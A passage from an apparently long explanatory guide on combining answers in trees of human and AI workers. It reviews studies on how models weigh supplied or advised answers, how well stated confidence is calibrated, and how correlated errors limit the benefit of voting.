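|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 70.8% |

The models' lack of knowledge explains only part of this. GPT-5.5 answered 62% of the questions correctly without the false sentence. But when the prompt quoted its earlier correct answer and then stated the false one, it gave the false answer 98% of the time. The models may have treated the sentence as a correction from the user, which would be reasonable in ordinary use. In a tree, models with the same habit would pass along almost any child answer that looked normal.

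The last column matters most to an experimenter. When told to use only the document, all five models gave the false answer every time. In a combining node's prompt, the instruction "use only the answers below" therefore produces nearly complete trust, while "use your own knowledge, these may be wrong" produces nearly complete distrust in three of the five models. Descriptions of the adviser had a smaller effect on people, whose average weight on advice was 0.48 when the adviser was described as expert and 0.32 when described as poor, though the comparison is loose because the manipulations differ. A study that doesn't report how its prompt told models to treat the answers leaves out much of what determined its results.

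Models also switched answers less often on well-known facts. When it had answered first, GPT-5.5 switched to the false answer on 95% of obscure facts and 71% of well-known ones. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) describes earlier work in which supplied text persuaded models least on facts that change over time or are in dispute. This is unfortunate, because a model's memory of such facts, such as the price of electricity, is the most likely to be out of date.

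Small changes in the text can matter as much as the choice of model. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, tested 31 open models on statements such as "The capital of Poland is London". Changing the form of the question shifted how often Qwen3-14B relied on memory by 95 percentage points. A coherent passage supporting the false claim made every model more likely to accept it, by a median of 19 points. Unrelated text between the claim and the question had mixed effects, and cut one model's acceptance by 39 points. It is therefore safer to put each child answer in the same place and form at every combining node.

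### How models respond to advice

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) used a design closer to that of the human advice experiments. Its main model, Gemma 3 12B, chose between two latitudes for a city. It then received an answer supposedly from another model, along with that model's stated accuracy, and chose again. When the advice disagreed with its first answer, Gemma changed its answer 39% of the time if the first answer was still visible and 85% of the time if it was hidden.

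With two options, it is easy to work out when switching makes sense. Suppose a worker is right with probability p, and an adviser who is right with probability a disagrees. The worker should switch only if

$$(1-p)\,a > p\,(1-a)$$

which simplifies to p < a. In other words, the worker should side with whoever is more likely to be right. Gemma, with its first answer hidden, gave in much too easily.

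| Adviser's stated accuracy | Switching makes sense below a confidence of | Gemma usually switched below a confidence of |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

On two-option questions, advice from an adviser with 50% accuracy, no better than a coin flip, usually changed Gemma's answer unless the model was at least 77% confident. Overall, opposing advice moved its confidence about 2.6 times as far as it should have, while supporting advice moved it by about the right amount. A fresh call at a combining node resembles the condition in which the model's earlier answer was hidden, because the prompt doesn't show what the model would have answered alone. Keeping an earlier guess in the prompt would make the model less likely to change its answer, whether or not the guess was right.

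*Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) found a different pattern in nine models. Each model had one clue of its own and the opinions of one to three equally reliable advisers. When clues and advisers were right 67% or 70% of the time, the models gave all the evidence too little weight. When both were right only 55% of the time, the models gave the advisers more than 1.55 times the ideal weight and their own clue 0.81 times. The 55% condition was always a legal case, though, so the subject matter may have caused the difference. The models may have avoided overreacting to advice in the 67% and 70% conditions because they reasoned step by step from stated probabilities, whereas Gemma answered at once.

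The source of an answer also matters, though it is not clear how much. Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha (2025), in *Human aversion?*, had GPT-4 combine two predictions and computed the weight it gave each one from how close its final figure was to that prediction. When the predictions had similar errors, one labelled as human got about 1.5 points less weight, out of 100, than one from an unnamed source. The paper calls this systematic discounting, but the difference is very small. Its more useful finding is that GPT-4's stated trust in each source did not match the weights it used, so an experimenter should compute the weights instead of asking the model for them. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) found that answers labelled as coming from human experts swayed models more than answers from other models did. The two results are compatible if models respond to the label "expert" rather than "human".

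When substituting one worker for another, it is best to leave out labels showing whether a person or a model gave each answer. If the parent knows that a person has replaced a model at the consumption node, the label may change the root answer even when the child answer stays the same.

Models may also yield to pressure more readily in one direction than the other. Wang (2026), in *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment*, had nine models make an estimate for an audit and then challenged it without new evidence. No model yielded significantly when the client's finance chief wanted a lower figure. When models did yield, they made their estimates more conservative, mostly at the request of a senior partner or a colleague. A test of a combining node should therefore include some child answers that are too high and some that are too low.

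### People and models on the same task

No published study seems to have computed the advice weight for people and models on the same questions. The closest is *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026), which gave 800 agents, all running on Llama-3.3-70B, a task that 764 people had already done. Two partners each chose one of nine locations, and locations with higher rewards also had a higher risk of an attack. The pair then went to the midpoint between their choices and shared the outcome.

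Both people and agents moved towards their partners. However, in a model fitted to their choices, the weight on the partner was 0.34 for people and 0.21 for agents, and it was zero or negative for 42% of the agents. People also responded to their partner's latest move, while agents showed no detectable response to it.

These weights measure concern for a partner's outcome, so they don't belong in the bus calculation. The agents also had instructions to be cautious, neutral or bold, which may have made them less flexible. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that models always defer more than people do. Models seem to defer readily to a stated fact, but this model gave its partner less weight than people did when the disagreement was about how much risk to take.

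### Why neither full trust nor full distrust is right

A parent that always adopts its children's answers passes on all their mistakes, but if it always ignores them, the tree's answer is just one worker's opinion. DeepSeek did something similar to the latter when it supplied "magic numbers" from memory without reading the text.

For numbers, the right weight depends on how accurate each source is. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) gives the relation

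$$w = \frac{r}{1+r}$$

where r is how precise the worker takes the advice to be, relative to the worker's own estimate. (Precision is one divided by the variance of the error.) The human average of 0.39 implies an r of 0.64, so people act as if advice were about two thirds as precise as their own judgement. The switch in the bus tree comes at an r of about 0.29.

If the parent's memory is typically off by 0.3 kWh and the child by 0.15 kWh, and their errors are independent, then r is 4 and the best weight is 0.8. The typical error is 0.134 kWh with that weight, 0.15 kWh with full trust and 0.3 kWh with full distrust. Full trust therefore adds very little error when the child is clearly better informed. A compromise helps most when the two are about equally accurate.

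This assumes that both figures estimate the same quantity. If 1.2 comes from a test without heating and 1.8 is the average over a cold year, a compromise of 1.44 does not estimate either quantity. The parent should find out what each figure covers and use the one that fits the question it is answering.

Names and yes-or-no answers can't be averaged either, so the parent has to choose. Let s be the share of conflicts in which the child is right, counting only those where either the child or the parent is right. Always accepting the child answer succeeds with frequency s. With the rates from *ClashEval*, GPT-4o would succeed with frequency

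$$0.903\,s + 0.327\,(1-s)$$

One model's choices about which child answers to accept beat accepting all of them only if child answers are right in less than 77% of conflicts, and beat refusing all of them only if they are right in more than 43%. For Claude Opus, the range is 32% to 86%. If child answers are right in 90% of conflicts, both models would do better to accept every one. The models are old and the rates will differ in a real tree, but an experimenter can measure the same rates for any worker by planting true and false child answers in copies of a node.

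### What a combining node should record

A reader who sees only "€0.216 per km" can't tell that the worker split the difference between two consumption figures. The record should contain the worker's initial estimate, the child answer as it arrived, the figure the worker used, and a short reason. For example, a worker might write, "My estimate was 1.2, from a brochure. The child answer was 1.8, a yearly average with heating. I used 1.8 because the question covers a full year." The record should also include the instructions on how to treat child answers.

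Collecting the initial estimate can change the result, as it did for Gemma. For a model, the experimenter can ask for the estimate in a separate call and keep it out of the combining prompt. People remember what they wrote, so it is better to split them at random into two groups and show the child answer to only one. If the group that doesn't see it averages 1.2 kWh and the group that does averages 1.44, the average weight is 0.4, but the experimenter can't tell who compromised between the two answers and who chose one of them.

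The initial estimate, the child answer and the final estimate are more useful together than the weight alone, which becomes erratic when the child answer is close to the initial estimate. If the worker starts at 1.20, receives 1.22 and uses 1.25, the weight is 2.5, although the estimate has barely changed. *Advice taking when the stakes are high* notes that perhaps fewer than 5% of weights in studies of people fall outside the range from 0 to 1. A weight outside that range may point to a mistake, such as a misread unit, if the child answer is far from the initial estimate.

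A program should compare the figures wherever it can. *Task Matters* (2025) warns that a model's own knowledge may bias it when it acts as a judge. It might mark a parent wrong for using a correct child answer that it doesn't believe. The paper also found that conflicts between memory and text do little harm on tasks that need little knowledge. At the electricity-cost node, a program could do the multiplication with the child answers as they stand, and the worker would only need to flag any figure that looks wrong and explain why.

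## How far a worker's stated confidence can be trusted

A parent should give a child answer more weight the more likely it is to be right, and the simplest way to estimate that likelihood is to ask the worker that produced the answer. A worker at the electricity-price node might return "€0.15, 90% sure". The parent can use the 90% to decide how much to rely on the price, and the experimenter can use it to decide whether to repeat the node, split it further or send it to an expert.

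When workers overstate their confidence, a tree looks much more likely to be right than it is. Suppose a root answer needs six nodes to be right, each worker reports 90%, and errors are independent. The p^n rule then gives the tree a 53% chance of being right. If workers who report 90% are right only 75% of the time, the true chance is 18%.

### Measuring confidence

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. A well-calibrated worker gets 90% of the answers right to which they attach a confidence of 90%. (For a numerical answer, the worker has to give a range, such as "90% sure that it is between 1.1 and 1.3 kWh".)

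Take n answers, and let pᵢ be the stated confidence in answer i, with yᵢ equal to 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the two:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i-y_i)^2$$

A perfect Brier score is 0, and a worker who always says 50% scores 0.25. If an answer has a true chance q of being right and the worker states p, the expected score is q(1 − q) + (p − q)². This is lowest when p equals q, so a bonus based on the Brier score gives people a reason to report what they really think.

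Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into bands of similar confidence and averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\lvert c_b-a_b\rvert$$

Here n_b is the number of answers in band b, c_b is their average stated confidence and a_b is the share that are right. The result depends somewhat on how the experimenter draws the bands.

A worker can have an ECE of zero and still be no more confident when right than when wrong. Researchers use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means that confidence doesn't separate them at all, and 1 means that it separates them perfectly.

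Suppose Anna and Ben each answer 20 questions and get 15 right. Anna always says she is 90% confident. Ben says 95% on ten questions and gets nine of them right, and says 85% on the other ten and gets six right. The last two rows of the table replace each stated confidence with the share of answers given at that confidence that were right.

| Worker | Confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
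| Anna | 90% on all 20 | 0.15 | 0.210 | 0.5 |
| Ben | 95% on ten, 85% on ten | 0.15 | 0.198 | 0.7 |
| Anna, corrected | 75% on all 20 | 0 | 0.188 | 0.5 |
| Ben, corrected | 90% on ten, 60% on ten | 0 | 0.165 | 0.7 |

The correction makes both workers perfectly calibrated, but Anna's figures still give no clue to which five answers are wrong.

### Three ways to get a figure

People and models can both state their confidence as a number. A model also assigns a probability to each possible next token, and some companies let customers see these probabilities. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the token "B" can serve as the model's confidence in answer B. On an open question, the experimenter can show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true or false, and read the probability of "true". The experimenter can also ask the same question several times and use the share of replies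 that agree as the model's confidence. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) likens this last method to one theory of human confidence, in which people feel sure when the candidate answers that come to mind agree.

Token probabilities often separate right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence does. In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, every model stated a confidence above 80% whether it was right or wrong, but token probabilities above 80% were more common for right answers. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that stated confidence was often slightly better calibrated than token probabilities in GPT-4o and two Llama models. These results are compatible because confidence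 can be well calibrated, matching how often a model is right overall, without being higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

Token probabilities are little help with reasoning models. Michael and colleagues note that a chain of thought containing "the answer should be C" strongly biases the probability of C as the final answer. Comparing repeated answers for agreement works with any model, but it multiplies the number of calls, and a model that repeats the same mistake will still give matching answers. Stated confidence is the only one of these three measures that both people and models can give in a single reply.

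### Confidence on hard questions

Decades of experiments have found that people are, on average, too sure of their answers. They are more overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones, a pattern psychologists call the hard-easy effect. One explanation is that difficulty affects accuracy directly but confidence only loosely, so confidence falls too little as questions get harder. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), beginners who said they were 100% sure scored about 35% on average, or about 45% with a model's help.

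Michael and colleagues found the same pattern in 11 models from 2024 and 2025. Across all their questions, the models' stated confidence averaged 88%, and they were right 79% of the time. In one set, each model was given a person's sex and an age they had already reached, then guessed their age at death and stated the chance that the guess was within a certain margin. With a margin of one year, stated confidence was 34%, while the true chance, taken from official life tables, was about 10%. With a margin of 20 years, stated confidence was 80.5% and the true chance was 92%.

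### People and models on the same questions

The most extensive direct comparison is *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025). It reports five studies with between 106 and 502 people each, along with chatbots that were free to use between late 2023 and early 2025. The tasks were predicting American football results, predicting Oscar winners, recognising quick sketches, and answering two sets of two-option questions, one of trivia that is hard to look up and one about an unnamed university that was impossible to look up. Participants rated their confidence in every answer and estimated their total score at the end. In the last three studies, they also did a short practice round and then predicted their score. The table gives the averages for the two question sets.

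| Worker | Trivia: right (of 22) | Predicted | Estimated afterwards | University: right (of 30) | Predicted | Estimated afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 11.5 | 11.2 | 9.7 | 15.5 | 18.0 | 16.7 |
| ChatGPT | 13.8 | 17.1 | 17.2 | 16.3 | 22.7 | 22.9 |
| Gemini | 9.8 | 14.8 | 16.5 | 16.7 | 17.8 | 20.2 |
| Claude Sonnet | 16.2 | 14.1 | 15.1 | 19.3 | 18.9 | 20.3 |
| Claude Haiku | 13.2 | 14.8 | 13.7 | 14.1 | 18.0 | 17.5 |

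Cash and colleagues also measured how far each participant's estimate was from that participant's own score. Across the five studies, the models came closer than people in 13 of 24 comparisons and did worse in seven. In the football study, people's estimates missed their own success rate by an average of 15.7 percentage points, and ChatGPT's by 9.4. With about 14 games a week, luck would make even a forecaster who knew their long-run success rate exactly miss by about 10 points, so ChatGPT could hardly have done better.

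Neither people nor models were good at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. People's AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.58 on four of the tasks, and the models' was between 0.48 and 0.75. Everyone did better on the sketches, where people scored 0.79 and the two models about 0.75. Gemini was terribly calibrated on that task, recognising fewer than one sketch in 20 and estimating afterwards that it had recognised 14. Its confidence was still fairly good at ranking its right answers above its wrong ones, though it had few right answers to rank.

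These AUROC figures pool everybody's answers. When Cash and colleagues computed a separate AUROC for each person in the football study, the average was 0.62, compared with 0.52 for the pooled answers. Two people who are equally confident may state different numbers, such as 80% and 60%, which makes the pooled ranking less accurate. ChatGPT's figure was also higher when computed this way, at 0.61 instead of 0.55, so the small number of games per participant may explain part of the difference. The pooled figure is the relevant one for a tree in which a different person works on each node.

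People and models were sometimes overconfident on the same items. On the sketches, the correlation between people's and ChatGPT's overconfidence was 0.91, and on the university questions people's correlations with the four models were between 0.51 and 0.67. On the trivia questions there was practically no correlation. A second opinion from the other kind of worker is therefore more likely to expose a confident mistake on tasks like the trivia questions than on tasks like the sketches.

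ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested 15 newer models and one human volunteer on 200 private multiple-choice questions. The volunteer had internet access and one minute per question. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best Brier scores, at 0.103, and the volunteer scored 0.105. Five models did worse than the 0.1875 that a worker would get by guessing at random among four options and always stating 25%.

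The volunteer and Gemini 3.1 Pro had nearly the same Brier score, but that score also rewards accuracy, and Gemini was right 82.7% of the time and the volunteer 70.5%. If each had stated their own accuracy rate as their confidence on every question, the volunteer would have scored 0.208 and Gemini 0.143. The volunteer's actual score was half of 0.208, while Gemini's was less than a third below 0.143, so the volunteer's confidence carried more information. A quarter of the questions were unknowable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day, so some of the uncertainty was easy to spot. One volunteer is also far too few to represent people in general.

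Experts' confidence in their own field seems to be a useful guide to whether they are right. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* found that both experts and models were right more often when they were more confident. The models' confidence was calculated from the difference in perplexity between two abstracts, not stated by the models. The paper calls both groups calibrated, but this trend is evidence only that confidence helps separate right answers from wrong ones, not that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time.

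### Whether doing the task helps

People estimated their own scores more accurately after finishing the sketches than before. Their average error fell from 2.95 sketches to 2.36, while ChatGPT's rose from 1.47 to 3.67. Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, a press article about the research, reports that only the humans appeared able to adjust.

The trivia results don't fit that summary, because both Claude models' estimates improved after the task and people's did not. People became so pessimistic that they estimated 9.7 right answers out of 22, when guessing would give 11. On the university questions, estimates improved for people and Claude Haiku but got worse for the other three models. Doing a task seems to improve people's estimates sometimes, and it never clearly worsened them in these studies, while the effect on models seems to depend on the model.

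Nobody told the participants their scores in the main rounds, so these studies don't test learning from feedback. Steyvers and Peters report that feedback can improve people's calibration. To improve a model's calibration in a fresh call, the experimenter has to put earlier scores in the prompt, train the model further or correct its confidence figures afterwards.

### Whether reasoning models do better

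*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that six reasoning models were better calibrated than their ordinary counterparts in 33 of 36 comparisons. Higher accuracy doesn't fully explain this. On one set of factual questions, the reasoning version of GLM-4 was right less often than the ordinary version (57% against 64%), yet it had a lower ECE (0.209 against 0.246) and a higher AUROC (0.72 against 0.64). The reasoning models' calibration improved gradually over the chain of thought, and ordinary models' calibration also improved when examples led them to consider alternatives and check their work.

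Michael and colleagues found a larger difference on the life-expectancy questions, where the average ECE was 0.037 for reasoning models and 0.150 for the others. That task probably makes reasoning models look better calibrated than they generally are, because a model can calculate its confidence from what it knows about mortality. A worker has no similar way to calculate the chance that it has read the wrong line of a tariff sheet.

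Reasoning models can still be badly overconfident on hard questions. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled answers to mathematics questions from three small models. Fewer than 5% of the answers had a stated confidence below 50%, and wrong answers clustered at the same few high values as right ones. They then trained one model with a penalty for miscalibration. This reduced the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy (ECE), but its confidence became no better at separating right answers from wrong ones (AUROC). On a harder set of problems, the trained model's accuracy was 39.1% lower but its confidence was only 9.7% lower.

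They attribute this to the training method, in which a model learns only from the confidence values it happens to try. Training the models first on examples spread across the whole range of confidence values improved both calibration and separation.

Larger models have the same problem on research questions. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to choose 100 open problems in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of solving, and to state the chance for each. After they removed problems that were already solved or badly stated, 87 remained. The model gave itself an average chance of 62% and solved nine, or 10%. Its Brier score of 0.351 was worse than the 0.25 it would have got by saying 50% every time.

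The ranking was still useful. The model solved four of the 17 problems (24%) it had rated at 75% or higher and five of the other 70 (7%). The ranking's AUROC was 0.71, although with only nine successes the true value could easily be 0.2 higher or lower. Letting the model choose problems it rated highly also made overconfidence more likely, because such a list will contain many overestimates. The model made these forecasts before any attempt, so they are most relevant to a worker deciding whether to answer a question or split it.

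### Correcting the figures

A constant bias is easy to correct by recalibration. The experimenter includes some nodes with known answers, groups the replies to them by stated confidence, and replaces each stated figure with the share of replies in that group that were right. If workers are right on 75% of the known-answer nodes where they state 90% confidence, the experimenter reads every later "90%" as 75%, and the estimate for the six-node tree falls from 53% to 18%.

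Recalibration can't separate answers that the worker gave the same confidence. Anna gave all her answers the same figure, so they still share one figure after the correction. More generally, any rule that turns a higher stated figure into a higher corrected one keeps the answers in the same order, so the AUROC doesn't change.

The sample of scored nodes needs to be fairly large. With 100 scored answers and a true accuracy of 75%, the measured accuracy will usually fall within 8.5 points of the true figure. Across that range, the estimated chance that all six nodes in the six-node tree are correct runs from 9% to 34%.

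A single correction for all nodes may also do harm. Michael and colleagues' models were nine points overconfident overall but underconfident on the easiest life-expectancy questions, where subtracting nine points would have made the error worse. Correcting each band of stated confidence separately avoids this, provided that the scored nodes are about as difficult as the real ones.

### Whether a correction carries over

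The results from Cash and colleagues suggest that a correction learned on one task can fail on a similar one. After answering, people underestimated their scores on the trivia questions by 8 percentage points and overestimated them on the university questions by 4. A correction learned on the trivia questions would therefore have added 8 points to the university estimates, when it should have subtracted 4. Different people answered the two sets of questions. ChatGPT-4o overestimated its scores by 15 and 22 points, so a correction would have helped but been too small.

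Training a model to report confidence has similar limits. In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) asked each model the same question many times to see how consistent its answers were. They converted this consistency into a realistic confidence and trained the model to state it. On school mathematics problems, GPT-4.1-mini's ECE fell from 0.75 to 0.04 and its AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.76, with little change in accuracy across the tasks. Such training can improve separation, which recalibration can't, because it changes the confidence the model gives each answer.

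The gains were smaller on medical and legal questions that were not part of the training. Learning to state their confidence on a single question didn't reliably help the models choose which of two questions they were more likely to get right, or vice versa. Training on both tasks together worked better.

The jobs in a tree differ from each other more than two sets of trivia questions do. Suppose a worker always states 90% confidence, but is right 75% of the time when answering and 50% of the time when combining. An experimenter who scores only the answering nodes would correct the 90% to 75% for both jobs. A tree that needs three nodes of each kind to be right would then appear to have an 18% chance of success, when the true chance is 5%. Nobody seems to have tested whether corrections carry over between splitting, answering, combining and checking, so it is safest to score a sample of each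 job. Splits are the hardest to score, because a poor split may contain no single wrong answer.

### Choosing which nodes to check

Some decisions need good calibration, while others need only a good ranking. If the budget allows a fixed number of expert checks, the experimenter can send the expert the nodes with the lowest stated confidence, whatever the percentages are. Suppose six nodes must all be right and an expert who makes no mistakes can take three. If Anna did all six, the experimenter has to choose three at random, and the tree has a 42% chance of being right (0.75³). If Ben did all six and gave 95% for three and 85% for the other three, the expert takes the 85% nodes and the tree has a 73% chance of being right (0.9³).

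If the number of checks isn't fixed, the percentages matter. A check that costs c is worth making on an answer with probability p of being right when

$$(1-p)\,L > c$$

where L is the loss from a wrong answer. If a check costs €10 and a mistake costs €50, every answer below 80% is worth checking. Anna's stated 90% would lead the experimenter to check nothing, although her true accuracy of 75% justifies checking everything. In the same way, a child's inflated 90% can persuade a parent that is 80% likely to be right to drop its own answer.

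Stated confidence is a poor guide to which of two models should get a node. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) asked 20 models whether they could solve particular questions. On factual questions, the models largely agreed about what was hard and differed mainly in how readily they said yes. When one model said yes and another said no, the first was hardly more likely to do better, after adjusting for overall ability. Mathematics looked like an exception, but the reasoning models had started solving those problems when asked about their confidence.

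Models were mostly asked whether they could answer a question before they tried it, and could say only yes or no, so a percentage given with a finished answer may be more informative. Even so, a model's low confidence is better evidence that the question is hard for models in general than that another model would do better. Splitting the question or sending it to a person may therefore be better than trying a second model.

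*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models were more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as a user's. Some wrong answers got close to 0% confidence when presented as a user's and up to 60% when presented as the model's own. Confidence is therefore probably more reliable when it comes from a fresh call that doesn't attribute the answer to the model. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) reduced overconfidence by asking for the confidence before the answer, in a separate prompt. Confidence given beforehand measures how hard the question looks, so it can help decide whether to split a node, but it can't distinguish a right answer from a wrong one to the same question.

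The wording of a model's answer can affect a person's trust in it more than the model's actual uncertainty does. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed people answers with explanations and asked how likely each answer was to be right. People overestimated the models' accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. Opening each explanation with words that matched the model's token-based confidence, such as "I am not sure", made people's judgements more accurate. A human parent should therefore get the corrected percentage along with the answer, and an explanation no longer than the job requires.

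## Repeating a node and taking a vote

When a worker's confidence doesn't show which answers are wrong, the experimenter can give the same node to several workers and keep the most common answer. If three workers look up the electricity price and return €0.15, €0.15 and €0.17, the parent gets €0.15.

### When a vote works

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet showed that a majority of voters becomes almost certain to be right as their number grows, as long as each voter is right more often than wrong and they make their mistakes independently. On a yes-or-no question, if three independent workers are each right with probability p, the majority is right with probability

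$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$$

At 80% each, three workers give about 90% and nine give 98%. Voting backfires when workers are usually wrong. At 40% each, three workers give only 35%. (With more than two possible answers, it is enough for the right answer to be more common than any single wrong one.)

A shared error is a mistake that several workers make on the same node, so a vote can't remove it. Suppose workers are still right 80% of the time overall, but all give the same wrong answer on 10% of nodes. On the remaining nodes they err independently and are right eight times out of nine. The table compares the two cases for a single node and for a tree in which 20 nodes must all be right.

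| Votes per node | Node right, independent errors | Tree right, independent errors | Node right, 10% shared errors | Tree right, 10% shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 1% | 80% | 1% |
| 3 | 90% | 11% | 87% | 6% |
| 9 | 98% | 67% | 90% | 12% |
| Very many | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 90% | 12% |

With three votes, the shared errors lower accuracy by only three points per node, which would be easy to miss in a small trial. With nine votes, they are enough to make a tree fail most of the time when it would otherwise usually work.

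Nine workers can disagree on most nodes and still all be wrong on the same few, so disagreement doesn't show that their errors are independent. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) defines useful diversity as weakly correlated errors, not spread among the answers.

### Copies of one model

Repeated calls to one model are independent in a narrow sense, because the randomness in one call doesn't affect the next. But every call draws from the same probability distribution. If a model answers 1.2 kWh 70% of the time at a node where the right answer is 1.8, then 1.2 wins a vote of nine calls about 90% of the time. Adding more calls only makes the model's most common answer more likely to win.

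Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, measured how often the most common answer is wrong. For a course assignment, 53 graduate students drew 50 answers per question from models in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family. One question set was GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions with four options. In 77% of GPT-4.1's results on these questions, at least 80% of the answers agreed, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those results. Answers from the smaller GPT-4.1-mini agreed less often and were about as accurate.

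These were very hard questions for GPT-4.1, and a current model would get more of them right. Its copies could still agree on the ones it gets wrong.

### Different models

Using several models helps less than one might expect, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examines multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair got wrong. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had been picking wrong answers at random. On another, with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although no public information connects them, so different brand names don't guarantee different models.

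Sharing a developer raised agreement by only 2 percentage points on the smaller leaderboard and 7 on the larger one, after adjusting for accuracy and other features. More accurate models agreed more on their mistakes, even across companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend in 130 models after subtracting the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so the trend does not seem to arise just because good models fail only on hard questions, where all models fail.

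Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, worked out what such a panel is worth. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. If φ is the average correlation between two models' errors, k votes carry about as much information as

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\varphi}$$

independent ones. The correlation was 0.39, so nine votes were worth 2.2, and no number of similar models could be worth more than 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%, while independent voters with the same error rates would have reached about 94%.

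Newer studies also find that models from one family are only a little more alike than models from different families. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) compares 15 models on a mixture of benchmarks and on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) compares how pairs of models judge true and false claims. Its figures in the table come from verdicts read from the models' internal activity, not from written answers.

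| Study | Error correlation within a family | Error correlation across families |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Chen, mixed benchmarks | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen, MMLU-Pro | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Gorbett and colleagues | 0.36 | 0.26 |

A vote cannot produce the right answer to a node if every model gets it wrong. Chen ran 67 models on 330 competition mathematics problems, and all of them missed the same 17 (5.2%), though a few of those may have a faulty reference answer. When Chen asked GPQA questions without answer options, there were 12.7% that every model tested got wrong. If a tree had 20 nodes as hard as the questions in these two sets, even a perfect way of choosing among the models' answers would get all 20 right only 34% of the time in mathematics and 7% in science.

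Real votes do worse than that limit, because the right answer may be in the minority. For 98.4% of the questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models gave the right answer. A majority vote was right on 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

### A million steps decided by vote

Votes among copies of one model can work extremely well, as in the Towers of Hanoi run of more than a million moves. For each move, Meyerson and colleagues drew answers from GPT-4.1-mini until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. If the right answer has probability p and faces a single wrong rival, a required lead of k votes picks the right one with probability

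$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

If the model gets one move in 1,000 wrong, roughly the rate measured for replies of normal length, a perfect run of 1,048,575 moves is practically impossible without voting. Requiring the winning answer to lead by two votes raises the chance of a perfect run to 35%, and requiring a lead of three raises it to 99.9%. Most moves then need only three calls, because the program makes more only when the first three answers differ.

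The formula depends on errors being independent, and Meyerson and colleagues tested whether they were. They ran the model twice on the same 10,000 moves, and it got no move wrong both times. With an error rate of one in 1,000, it would have gotten about ten moves wrong both times if it always failed on the same ones.

The errors were not perfectly independent, though. One move took 18 votes. In the published wrong answers for that move, the model misread which disk was on top of a peg, a mistake it made unusually often in that position. The right answer still won because it was more common. Discarding overlong and malformed replies also reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong.

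The puzzle suited voting. The prompt gave the model the strategy, so it never had to plan. The moves were small and about equally hard, and each had one exact answer that a program could compare across replies. The multiplication at the bus tree's electricity-cost node is a similar task. Voting is less suited to the question of how much electricity an electric bus uses per km, because if the wording omits winter heating, every copy may leave it out and return 1.2 kWh.

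### Votes among people

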